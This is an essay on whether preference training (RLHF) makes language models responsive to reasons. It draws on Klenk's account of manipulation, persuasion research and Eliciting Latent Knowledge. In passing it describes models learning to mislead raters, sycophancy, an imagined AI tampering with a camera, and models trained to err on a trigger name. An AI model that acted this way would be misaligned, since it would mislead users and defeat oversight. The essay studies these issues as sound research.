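# Does training on human approval make language models responsive to reasons?

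## How preference training works and what it means to track reasons

Preference training is the stage in building a chatbot when developers adjust a language model to produce answers people prefer. The model has already learned to write from a very large body of text, and preference training changes which of its many possible answers it gives. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people chose. On one philosophical account of manipulation, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect on people and is indifferent to giving them reasons. A system trained to win approval seems to fit that description, but whether it does depends on why people approve of certain answers and how much of that the model learns.

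Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen every day for a sore back. The chatbot produces two answers. One warns that daily ibuprofen can weaken the effect of his tablets and strain his kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. The other says that ibuprofen is a common painkiller, sold without prescription, and that he need not worry. A rater (whoever compares or scores answers to produce the training signal) picks the answer with the warning. The developers train the model on that choice and many thousands of others, after which it gives such answers more often.

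A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something, as distinct from something that merely causes the belief or action. The effect on his kidneys is a reason for the man to look for another painkiller. The soothing tone of the other answer might well cause him to take ibuprofen, but it isn't a reason to take it. The rater may have preferred the answer she chose because she knew about the kidneys, because it was longer, or because its mention of a pharmacist sounded responsible. The data record only her approval, meaning that she preferred one answer to the other, whatever the cause.

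### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. The researchers started with GPT-3 after pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. That objective doesn't include helping users, but most of what such a model can write about ibuprofen must come from this stage, because the internet contains a lot of pharmacology and the later stages add comparatively little text. Next, 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all.

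Contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and each ranking yielded pairs in which one answer ranked above another. OpenAI had picked these contractors partly for how well their rankings agreed with its researchers' own. It asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The contractors' approval therefore reflected OpenAI's instructions about what to approve.

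The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, rather than the chatbot itself. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers it predicts the contractors would prefer. In the last step the chatbot, which researchers now call the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely (in an idealised case, a short formula gives the resulting policy exactly). Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers. But most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from the earlier model, which had only imitated demonstrations, so as the last step went on, the reward model was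 scoring answers less and less like the ones people had ranked.

The kidney risk can affect the final model's answers by this route only if a contractor notices it and prefers the answer that mentions it. The reward model then has to give higher scores to some feature that goes with mentioning the risk, and the policy has to shift towards answers with that feature. The contractor's judgement is the only step where anyone compares an answer with the pharmacology. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

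Developers have since mixed human comparisons with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's rewards are meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published statement of how models should behave, and whether users like them. An update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reinforcement learning for language models now also includes verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer against a known solution, and rubric rewards for open-ended tasks. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit items. For the ibuprofen question, the items might be whether the answer mentions the interaction with lisinopril and whether it tells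 the man to ask a pharmacist. An AI judge marks each item. In the version that *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes, each item gets a yes-or-no verdict, and the reward combines these verdicts using a weight for each item.

These methods differ in how much they depend on approval. When a program confirms that a sum is right, the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's preference, although somebody still had to decide to reward correctness and by how much. An AI judge is also a rater, and its verdicts are approval in the sense used here. A rubric narrows what the judge may approve of, but it creates what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calls "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier". Raters matter most when no program can check the answer, as with most advice about painkillers, careers or marriages. Much of what people ask chatbots is like this. Among the InstructGPT comparison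 prompts, 45.6 per cent asked the model to generate text and another 11.2 per cent asked it to brainstorm.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

All this looks suspect under an account of manipulation by Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. Revealing reasons means showing the target what counts in favour of the belief or action. Because the influence must have a goal, the definition excludes accidents. Other accounts define manipulation by something the manipulator does, such as hiding the influence or tricking the victim, whereas Klenk defines it by the lack of a purpose to reveal reasons behind the choice of means.

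Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win the election. On Klenk's view, she is manipulating the voters, however good the arguments are. By the same logic, a chatbot could give the man the right answer about ibuprofen, including the part about his kidneys, and still meet the criterion for manipulation.

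Klenk's earlier *(Online) Manipulation* put the view in terms of a person's state of mind. Someone manipulates when they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons there may be for it. They may still care a lot about the reasons themselves, as when parents are sure their child has reason to do as they ask and then use whatever works. Klenk adds that an action is either manipulative or not, though it can be more or less wrong, and he suspects that such influence is often permissible. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) describes it as negligence and compares it with what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who means to communicate something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true.

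A chatbot may not have a state of mind, and if it does, nobody can readily inspect it. For software, Klenk therefore replaces intention with function, which is roughly the effect that explains why a thing has the form it has. Some websites make a subscription very hard to cancel, and the function of that design is to lock customers in. A video site's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching. It may recommend an extremist video because the video holds attention, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it. On this functional reading, both influences are manipulative, whatever anyone intended.

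Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses a case similar to preference training. A company runs an automated test of competing web designs, and the software installs whichever brings in the most sales. The winning design may trap or mislead customers. Nobody chose to mislead them, but Klenk thinks the company may still count as acting manipulatively because it did not care how the sales came about. RLHF looks much like this, with answers in place of web designs and raters' preferences in place of sales. An important difference is that a sale shows only that a customer bought something, whereas a rater has been asked which answer is better and may have thought about it.

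Klenk's article also proposes, as an initial idea, a way to detect indifference. One asks what output would have been chosen if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this user in this situation, and compares it with what the system actually produced. A discrepancy is a sign of indifference. Finding no discrepancy proves little, since Gorin's politician might well pass the test. A candidate who sincerely wanted to inform the voters could use the same arguments. Klenk also sees a risk that the criterion might classify all generative AI as manipulative, which would make the label useless. He thinks that testimony, which people often accept on the speaker's credibility alone, is unlikely to be manipulation.

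Klenk applies the idea of indifference to the chatbots of his own day, which he thinks can be understood as bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense. But he leaves out preference training as a possible source of the indifference. He wrote that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards goals other than predicting text, and he described systems optimised for effective influence, for instance to raise sales in customer service, as a possible future use. Yet preference training was already in commercial use when the article appeared in February 2024. InstructGPT was two years old, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* had announced that the InstructGPT models were the default on the company's programming interface. Later in the article, Klenk describes the InstructGPT procedure, but as a possible remedy that depends on how well raters can spot manipulation.

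Winning approval is at least one function of a trained model's answers, even though the contractors who approved InstructGPT's answers were not the customers who later read them. One could defend the omission by saying that the training therefore did not select answers for their effect on those customers, so approval is not the kind of effect the criterion covers. This defence is weak even for InstructGPT, because the training used contractors' preferences in order to please other people as well. It fails for the thumbs-up button, where the person who approves is the person the answer was meant for. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, a preprint that starts from Frankfurt, goes further and argues that RLHF produces "structural indifference" to truth because it rewards answers for seeming sincere more than for being accurate. That argument depends on a disputed premise about what raters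 reward.

### Tracking reasons, directly and through raters

A rater is reason-sensitive if her judgements change when the reasons for an answer change. If the man with the sore back takes no blood-pressure tablets, has healthy kidneys and wants ibuprofen for two days, most of the reason for the warning is gone. A reason-sensitive rater will then prefer an answer that tells him he can probably take it, while a rater who rewards any mention of a pharmacist will still prefer the warning. A model is reason-tracking if its answers vary with the reasons for them, so that it warns the man on lisinopril and tells the other man he can probably take ibuprofen.

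A model tracks reasons indirectly if its answers vary with them only because raters' approval does, and directly if its answers would still vary with them after a change in what raters approve. If raters grew tired of warnings and started to prefer reassurance while the pharmacology stayed the same, then after retraining on their choices, a model that tracks the kidney risk only indirectly would drift towards reassurance, while one that tracks it directly would keep warning. Real models are probably a mixture. Some of their responsiveness to reasons comes from pretraining text in which people argue and explain, some from automatically checked rewards, and some from raters, so a model might track reasons directly in arithmetic but only indirectly when it advises on painkillers.

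Finally, influence is reason-indifferent when it is shaped to be effective and is not explained by an aim or function of revealing reasons to the person influenced. This version of Klenk's criterion applies to both people and software. It differs from failing to track reasons: Gorin's politician tracks reasons indirectly, through voters who respond to good arguments, but Klenk still judges her indifferent. So even if preference training made models track reasons, their influence could still be reason-indifferent.

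The inheritance view holds that training a model on human approval passes the raters' sensitivity to reasons on to the model. The divergence view holds that the training favors whatever raters approve of, even when reasons don't support it. Elements of both views appear in *Alignment of Language Agents*, where Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) discuss training two models to argue against each other before a human judge. They were hopeful that what people find convincing would correlate well with what is true and useful, but warned that any system with an incentive to convince people may end up deceiving them, because a simple lie is sometimes easier to get across than a complicated truth.

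## The case that training inherits raters' sensitivity to reasons

A rater who picks the answer with the kidney warning may well do so because of the danger it describes. If so, the pharmacology has affected the training signal, although the training code never mentions pharmacology. The inheritance view generalises from such cases, on the premise that raters mostly approve of answers for decent reasons.

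The view can be a claim about reliability, that the model's answers will come to vary with the reasons for them. It can also be a claim about function, that the model's trained habits are for giving well-supported answers, as a heart is for pumping blood. Neither claim implies the other. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. A gate that squeaks only in dry weather is a fairly reliable sign of dry weather, but indicating the weather is not what the squeak is for.

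### Calibration against a better instrument

Suppose someone puts an unmarked glass tube of alcohol in a water bath beside an accurate thermometer. She warms the water in steps, and at each step she scratches the thermometer's reading on the tube, level with the top of the alcohol. The tube then shows the temperature of whatever she puts it in, even without the thermometer. All its numbers came from another instrument, but that instrument's readings varied with the temperature, so the tube's readings do too.

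In preference training, raters take the place of the accurate thermometer and the reward model takes the place of the tube. The kidney risk changes which answer a reason-sensitive rater prefers. Her preference and thousands of others determine which answers the reward model scores highly, and those scores determine which answers the chatbot learns to give. If all these links hold, the chatbot tracks reasons indirectly, through the raters' approval, and different reasons would have led to different answers. If ibuprofen were harmless alongside lisinopril, informed raters would have preferred the reassuring answer, and the chatbot would now be giving it to the man with the sore back.

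An instrument can carry information about something it has no direct contact with. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take the example of a barometer from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, and neither causes the other. The link between a chatbot's answer and the man's kidneys is similarly indirect. The drugs' effects on the body shaped both the textbooks and the raters' judgements, and they also determine what will happen to him. But the link can break. A barometer in a pressurised aircraft cabin is no guide to the weather outside, and a chatbot whose raters judged only by tone is no guide to drug interactions, except where the right tone and the right pharmacology happen to go together.

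A reward model can learn to favor relevant reasons even if raters often miss them. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between an answer that mentions a real drug interaction and one that leaves it out. In 300 of these, the rater notices the interaction and picks the answer that mentions it. In the other 700, the rater misses it and chooses by length, layout or mood, and these choices split evenly. The answers that mention the interaction then win 650 times, which gives the reward model a consistent pattern to learn. But if the 700 choices instead favored the answers that leave it out by 500 to 200, perhaps because those were more soothing, the result would be a tie, and with any stronger lean those answers would win.

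Language models can do a great deal before any rater sees their answers, and Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses this to object to giving RLHF a large philosophical role. He asks whether the text that language models produce is meaningful. Some philosophers approach this question by asking whether the models' internal states are about anything, and argue that RLHF helps give them that content. Grindrod replies that it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" made the difference, when GPT-3 without any fine-tuning already improved on earlier fine-tuned models across a range of language tasks. If he is right about where the ability comes from, some of a chatbot's responsiveness to reasons must also come from pretraining rather than from its raters.

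This seems correct, but it weakens the inheritance view less than one might expect. Marking the scale is also a small part of making a thermometer, but nobody can read the temperature without it. A pretrained model can continue a page of a pharmacology textbook or a forum post that recommends ibuprofen to everyone. Raters' preferences affect which of these its answer resembles when the man asks his question. The inheritance view therefore needs only the claim that training on approval selects among abilities the model already has, and that this selection follows reasons to the extent that the raters did.

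The analogy is also weaker because the tube only registers the temperature, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot's answers towards higher scores. A heater wired to a thermostat can bring the thermostat to twenty degrees by warming the room or, if the heater stands too close, by warming the thermostat directly.

### Whether people tell strong arguments from weak ones

The argument starts from the premise that raters' judgements respond to reasons. Older psychological research supports this premise under some conditions.

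Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played undergraduates a recorded message arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject before graduating. Some students heard that their university might introduce the examination the following year, and others that it might do so in ten years, after they had left. Some heard strong arguments based on statistics and data, and others heard weak ones based on quotations, opinions and anecdotes. The researchers attributed the message either to a prestigious commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. The quality of the arguments largely determined how far students agreed if they might have to sit the examination, but the prestige of the source mattered more if they would never sit it.

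Petty and Cacioppo (1984) followed this up in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, where students received either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Students with something at stake agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak ones than after three. Students with nothing at stake tended to agree more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. A rater who prefers the longer of two answers on a subject that doesn't concern her would be behaving much like these students.

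Such studies also define a strong argument in a problematic way. The researchers tested arguments on other students and classed as "strong" the ones that prompted mostly favourable thoughts. The experiments therefore show that attentive people agree with each other about which arguments are good. The inheritance view also requires that the arguments be good by some standard independent of people's reactions, which the experiments don't show.

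Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argued that human reasoning evolved for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating the arguments others produce. Part of their evidence comes from a task with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that 9 per cent of students got it right working alone, against 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Mercier and Sperber's explanation is that people who could not find the argument for the 7 by themselves can recognise that it is right when somebody else gives it.

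Raters also evaluate answers that they didn't write. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge arguments more critically when they think someone else wrote them. Participants solved short logic problems and gave an argument for each solution. They later evaluated arguments presented as other people's, but one was their own. Of those who didn't notice, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when the solution it supported was wrong, so they were not just being harsher on arguments they thought were someone else's.

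None of this makes people neutral judges. In *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked students to judge only whether conclusions, some believable and some not, followed from their premises.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

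Validity raised acceptance in both columns, by an average of 32 percentage points, so the students were reason-sensitive in the sense used here. Believability, which they were supposed to ignore, raised it by an average of 47 points.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students judging policy proposals or logic puzzles. A paid annotator comparing two answers about ibuprofen has no personal stake in the outcome and may not know the pharmacology, and Petty and Cacioppo found that people with little motivation or ability to think an argument through relied on superficial cues. However, the annotator is instructed and paid to compare the answers. The experiments support the claim that reasons are normally among the things that influence people's judgements, which gives the inheritance view a starting point. They can't be used to estimate how much of a rater's approval is due to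 reasons on a particular kind of question, so researchers have had to measure that with people who rate AI answers.

### What a trained habit is for

Klenk judges software by its function, so why the chatbot warns people about their kidneys matters for his criterion, even if it does so reliably. The warnings look like the product of something indifferent to reasons if the chatbot gives them because they impressed raters, and less so if it gives them because they were appropriate.

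Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a more precise account of how a thing's history can determine what it is for. Shea builds on Ruth Millikan, who tied a trait's function to what its ancestors did that helped the trait spread, and on Fred Dretske, who applied similar ideas to learning within a single life. On Shea's account, a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that previously helped create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way. The reinforcement can come from natural selection, from the behaviour helping to keep an individual alive, or from learning through feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this account to chatbots.

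The standard example is a frog that snaps its tongue at small black things flying past. Some frogs once had a tendency to do this. Most of the small black things around them were flies, so these frogs ate better, lived longer and left more offspring, many of which had the same tendency. Frogs detect flies by their colour, but the snapping persisted because flies are food. If the specks had mostly been soot, the tendency would not have spread. So, on Shea's account, the snapping is for catching flies, or for catching food, and a frog that catches a speck of dirt has failed even though its tongue did what it usually does.

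For a language model, the counterpart of this history is training. Pretraining adjusts a model towards predicting what people write, so if people often write something false, a model that predicts the falsehood does well. Williams illustrates this with a story in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer still succeeds as a prediction of what people write, but it now fails as an answer to a question about Poland. Which verdict is correct depends on what the model's answers are for, and Williams thinks that the answers of a model with only pretraining are for predicting words.

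According to Williams, RLHF differs from pretraining because human reviewers read the answers, consider what they mean and judge them against criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. These judgements then drive the changes to the model, so RLHF tends to select against inappropriate answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness". In pretraining, appropriateness is a side effect of predicting words well, whereas in RLHF it is one of the causes of the model's dispositions. If this is right, approval training gives the chatbot's answers a function that includes being appropriate, and supporters of the inheritance view can reply to the charge that the whole process is indifferent.

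Williams is writing about whether models can represent the world, but a true answer isn't always the one that the reasons favour. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller sold without prescription, but that isn't what the man on lisinopril most needs to hear. Getting from Williams's conclusion to the inheritance view requires the further premise that raters also respond to which truths are relevant and how much weight they should carry. This is plausible for many questions, but it requires more of raters than spotting false statements.

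Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* by distinguishing two levels of function. A language model's proximate function is always to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its ultimate function is whatever the predictions are supposed to achieve. They argue that RLHF can give a model an ultimate function that concerns the world. Developers typically tell raters to rank answers by explicit norms, including honesty or truthfulness. A model that gets higher rewards for answers that match the facts acquires the function of producing such answers, so it fails at one of its functions when it states a falsehood.

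This argument depends on what the raters were told to do and whether they did it. OpenAI told the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's training answers to value truthfulness, but to put helpfulness to the user first. People who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT have no norm to follow. And a contractor who mistakenly believes that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril will mark down the true answer while sincerely trying to reward honesty. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this last case, because on their view a system can have a function that it often fails to perform. Prey animals, for example, have states whose function is to detect predators, even if they frequently react to predators that aren't there. But the functional version therefore gives the man with the sore back little assurance, since the model's answers could have the function of being right about his kidneys and still be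 wrong about them much of the time.

Others draw the line at fine-tuning for correctness in particular. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system capable of making assertions must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. Models that have had only pretraining fail this requirement, and models fine-tuned for correctness, or for what they call groundedness, may meet it. (They think such models still can't assert anything, because the people they interact with can't hold them to account.) A related argument came up in the debate over whether ChatGPT is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. Hicks and colleagues (2024) had described all of ChatGPT's output as bullshit. According to Wyatt's talk *Output first*, Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) objected that models fine-tuned for truth appear to track it, so it is misleading to describe them as wholly indifferent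 to truth. Their objection also applies to DeVilling's claim that RLHF makes a model structurally indifferent to truth, but only where the raters, or the program checking the answers, rewarded correctness, so it doesn't automatically extend to approval in general.

### Whether training selects only for approval

One objection is that the training algorithm uses only a score that predicts raters' approval, which reflects whatever they happened to prefer, and has no measure of appropriateness itself. One might therefore say that the only function of the chatbot's answers is to win approval.

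In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* things from selection *for* a property. His example is a toy with several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for small size, because size is what lets a ball through. The objection is that apt answers are like the green balls. Training may produce many of them, but it selects for whatever gets a high score.

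The comparison fails because colour has no influence on which balls get through the holes. If the child painted one of the smallest balls red, it would still reach the bottom. Appropriateness does influence which answers get high scores, as long as some of the raters are reason-sensitive. If the man weren't taking lisinopril and had no kidney problem, those raters would stop preferring the warning. Appropriateness is therefore one of the causes of high scores, and it acts through the raters' approval.

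Natural selection has the same structure. It favours traits that contribute to producing offspring, but those traits have different functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how it contributes. Approval plays the same role in preference training as offspring do in evolution, so it is natural to look past approval to whatever in the answers earned it. A defender of the inheritance view can say that, for many answers, the reasons earned it.

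A worse difficulty is deciding how far back to look for what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the philosopher Karen Neander's treatment of toads, which hunt much as frogs do. On her view, the states in a toad's brain that fire when prey goes by represent small, dark, moving things, because those are what the states respond to. On Shea's account, as Williams presents it, the frog's target is flies or food. Both philosophers appeal to selection but disagree about what it selected for. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that selection cannot settle such disputes. If every black speck in a pond is a fly, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at black specks eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring, so evolution cannot favour one over the other.

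Training data can have this gap. Suppose they contain many questions from people like the man on lisinopril and none from people like the healthy man who wants ibuprofen for two days. A model that warns about real interactions and a model that warns whenever anyone mentions ibuprofen would earn the same scores on every question, so the scores would not show whether the warnings are for protecting kidneys or for sounding careful.

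The gap closes if the training data include both men. If most raters are sensitive to reasons, they mark down the indiscriminate habit on the healthy man's question, and training favors warning selectively because that fits the reasons. If most raters like any mention of a pharmacist, training favors the indiscriminate habit because it sounds careful. This suggests that the functional version can't be true or false of preference training as a whole. It has to be assessed for each trained habit, by asking whether raters would still have approved if the reasons had been different, and whether the training data included cases that would have shown this.

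Raters' approval will usually have mixed causes, as the students' verdicts did in the experiment of Evans and colleagues, where both validity and believability counted. A model trained on such verdicts would acquire habits that survived partly because the answers were sound and partly because people already liked the conclusions. On Shea's account, both factors matter because both helped to stabilise the habits, but the account doesn't seem to provide a way of weighing one against the other. So RLHF can select against inapt answers because they are inapt, as Williams claims, and also against unwelcome answers because they are unwelcome. Williams's claim, if true, shows that the process is at least somewhat sensitive to reasons, but not that reasons prevail when they conflict with what raters want to hear.

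One could try to avoid the problem by basing functions on people's purposes instead of training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its training consisted only of predicting words. The system's parts get their functions from what they contribute, whether or not anyone knows about them. For example, Roman builders didn't know that certain minerals in their concrete formed structures that resist fracture in seawater. According to the abstract, forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because the builders wanted concrete that would last in the sea.

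This proposal largely removes the indeterminacy. OpenAI says it wants its rewards to capture whether answers are correct and helpful, so its chatbot would be malfunctioning if it flattered people instead. But this does little to support the inheritance view. The function would come from the developers' purposes, not from raters, and a chatbot could have the function of giving well-supported answers without ever having learned to give them. By the same rule, a chatbot deployed to keep people subscribed would have that as one of its functions.

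Suppose the objection succeeds and the only function of the trained answers is to win approval. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge a similar worry, that developers train models first to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear". They answer the related charge that language models merely predict words by pointing out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Similarly, if raters can tell sound answers from unsound ones, giving sound answers is a good way to win their approval, so training will tend to produce a model that gives them. The reliability version of the inheritance view therefore doesn't depend on the functional one. But the model would then track reasons because they work on the audience, as Gorin's politician does, and would stop doing so if something else worked better.

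## The case that training follows approval wherever it parts from reasons

On some prompts, something else does work better than good reasons. A rater who knows nothing about lisinopril may well prefer the soothing answer to the warning. A prompt is a divergence case if raters prefer an answer that the reasons do not favour. Supporters of the divergence view think these prompts reveal what approval training selects for everywhere, including on prompts where raters judge well. Their argument has four steps:

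1. The training signal records which answer a rater approved of, but not why she approved of it.
2. Training therefore reinforces an answer that won approval for a bad reason as strongly as one that won it for a good reason.
3. So in divergence cases, training pushes the model away from the answer that the reasons favour.
4. The model's agreement with reasons on other prompts is therefore a by-product of raters approving of well-supported answers there.

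Step 1 does little more than describe the data. Rubrics weaken it slightly, because a mark for "mentions the interaction with lisinopril" is more specific about what the answer was rewarded for. An AI judge can still award that mark by mistake.

Step 2 is true of a single comparison but less clearly true of thousands, where raters' individual quirks can cancel out. The argument therefore works only if many raters are swayed by the same bad reasons.

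Step 3 is only a tendency, because the reward model generalises across prompts. Suppose raters reward the mention of a drug interaction on most medical questions but overlook it on one. The reward model may still score the mention highly on that question, in effect correcting the raters' mistake. It can also make mistakes the raters did not, by applying a scoring pattern that was harmless on other prompts to one where it is harmful.

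Most of the dispute is about step 4, which a supporter of the inheritance view can deny while accepting the first three steps. A home-made thermometer with one wrong mark at 90 degrees may still read 20 degrees correctly, and not by accident. To defend step 4, supporters of the divergence view have to reject Williams's claim that RLHF selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. They would say that RLHF selects against answers that raters judged inappropriate. These are usually the same answers, but when the rater doesn't know about lisinopril, training selects against the appropriate one.

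### Changing the raters' errors and nothing else

One way to test what a model's answers depend on is to hold the reasons fixed, change the raters' errors, and see whether the trained model changes too. Imagine two companies that start from the same pretrained model and use the same prompts. The first company's raters know that ibuprofen can be risky with lisinopril, while the second company's raters believe this is a myth. The drugs act on the body in the same way in both cases, so if the first company's chatbot warns the man and the second company's reassures him, the raters' mistake explains the difference.

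The inheritance view relies on the opposite test, which holds the raters fixed and changes the reasons. A model can respond to changes in both the raters and the reasons, and a model trained by fairly competent raters probably does. Likewise, if the instrument used to mark the home-made thermometer's scale had read three degrees high, every mark would be three degrees off, but the thermometer would still track temperature.

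The counterfactual test therefore separates direct from indirect tracking of reasons, but doesn't show that a model fails to track them at all. A model whose answers change with its raters' errors may still give good answers, but only while the raters' judgement is good.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a looser version of this test. Training models with a flawed reward made people approve of their answers more often but barely made the answers more correct. Training with a better reward improved correctness, and the resulting model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that flaws in the first reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. The test is looser because the researchers replaced the reward rather than planting one particular error and checking whether the model learned it.

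A real model might also respond only partly. If its pretraining text contained a lot of pharmacology, it might keep warning the man after a little training by misinformed raters but stop after more.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

The counterfactual test compares models trained by different raters. A problem also arises for a single model whose raters were always right, because its good record doesn't show which rule it learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the room would show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. But a system that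 predicts this footage accurately must somehow represent the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. This training could produce either a direct translator, which puts the system's own representation of what happened into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions and gives that as its answer.

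When people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They differ only when a person would be fooled, and people can't reliably label those cases. Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator. If a person labels a fake diamond as real, the simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't.

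Cleverly designed training data would help, but only up to a point. Someone could tamper with the room herself and then label the footage, since she knows what she did. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter could match all her labels as well as a direct translator could by imitating an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. It would still miss tampering that relied on physics no person understands. AI assistants would help the labellers understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the system might still learn things that the assisted labellers had not.

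Proposals to change the training rather than the data ran into similar trouble. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, one idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance with the system's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary a lot without being more accurate.

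A chatbot asked about ibuprofen may have learned to give the best-supported answer or the answer raters would think best supported. When the raters are right, these are the same answer, so the training data can't show which it learned. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about an AI trained on flawless answers, where nothing in the training favours telling the truth over telling the questioner what he thinks is true. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes RLHF in terms that sound more like the human simulator. It says a tuned model in effect works out which of the words "users and raters would most approve of" are most likely to come next. But a model that tracked reasons directly would fit that description equally well wherever raters approved of the right things.

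The diamond case shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find. They find it plausible that translating what the system already represents is the most natural way to answer questions. Still, a model can represent the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the name "Bob". Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could usually still recover the correct answer. The researchers trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often approval training has the same effect.

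### Whether this is indifference to truth

Much of the divergence view's vocabulary comes from Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. Bullshit need not be false, but the bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing, since he seems to be telling people how things are while trying to do something else.

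Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the label "bullshit" to ChatGPT in 2024. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their distinction between "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. The divergence view needs only the soft kind, so defending it doesn't require deciding whether a chatbot has intentions.

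DeVilling blames RLHF specifically for bullshit, meaning assertions whose force depends on the impression they make rather than on the evidence for them. One example is a commercial chatbot that in October 2024 gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it apologised and said it should not have given a time. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces such assertions by design, because "truth carries no gradient". A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model, so DeVilling means that whether an answer is true makes no difference to the adjustment.

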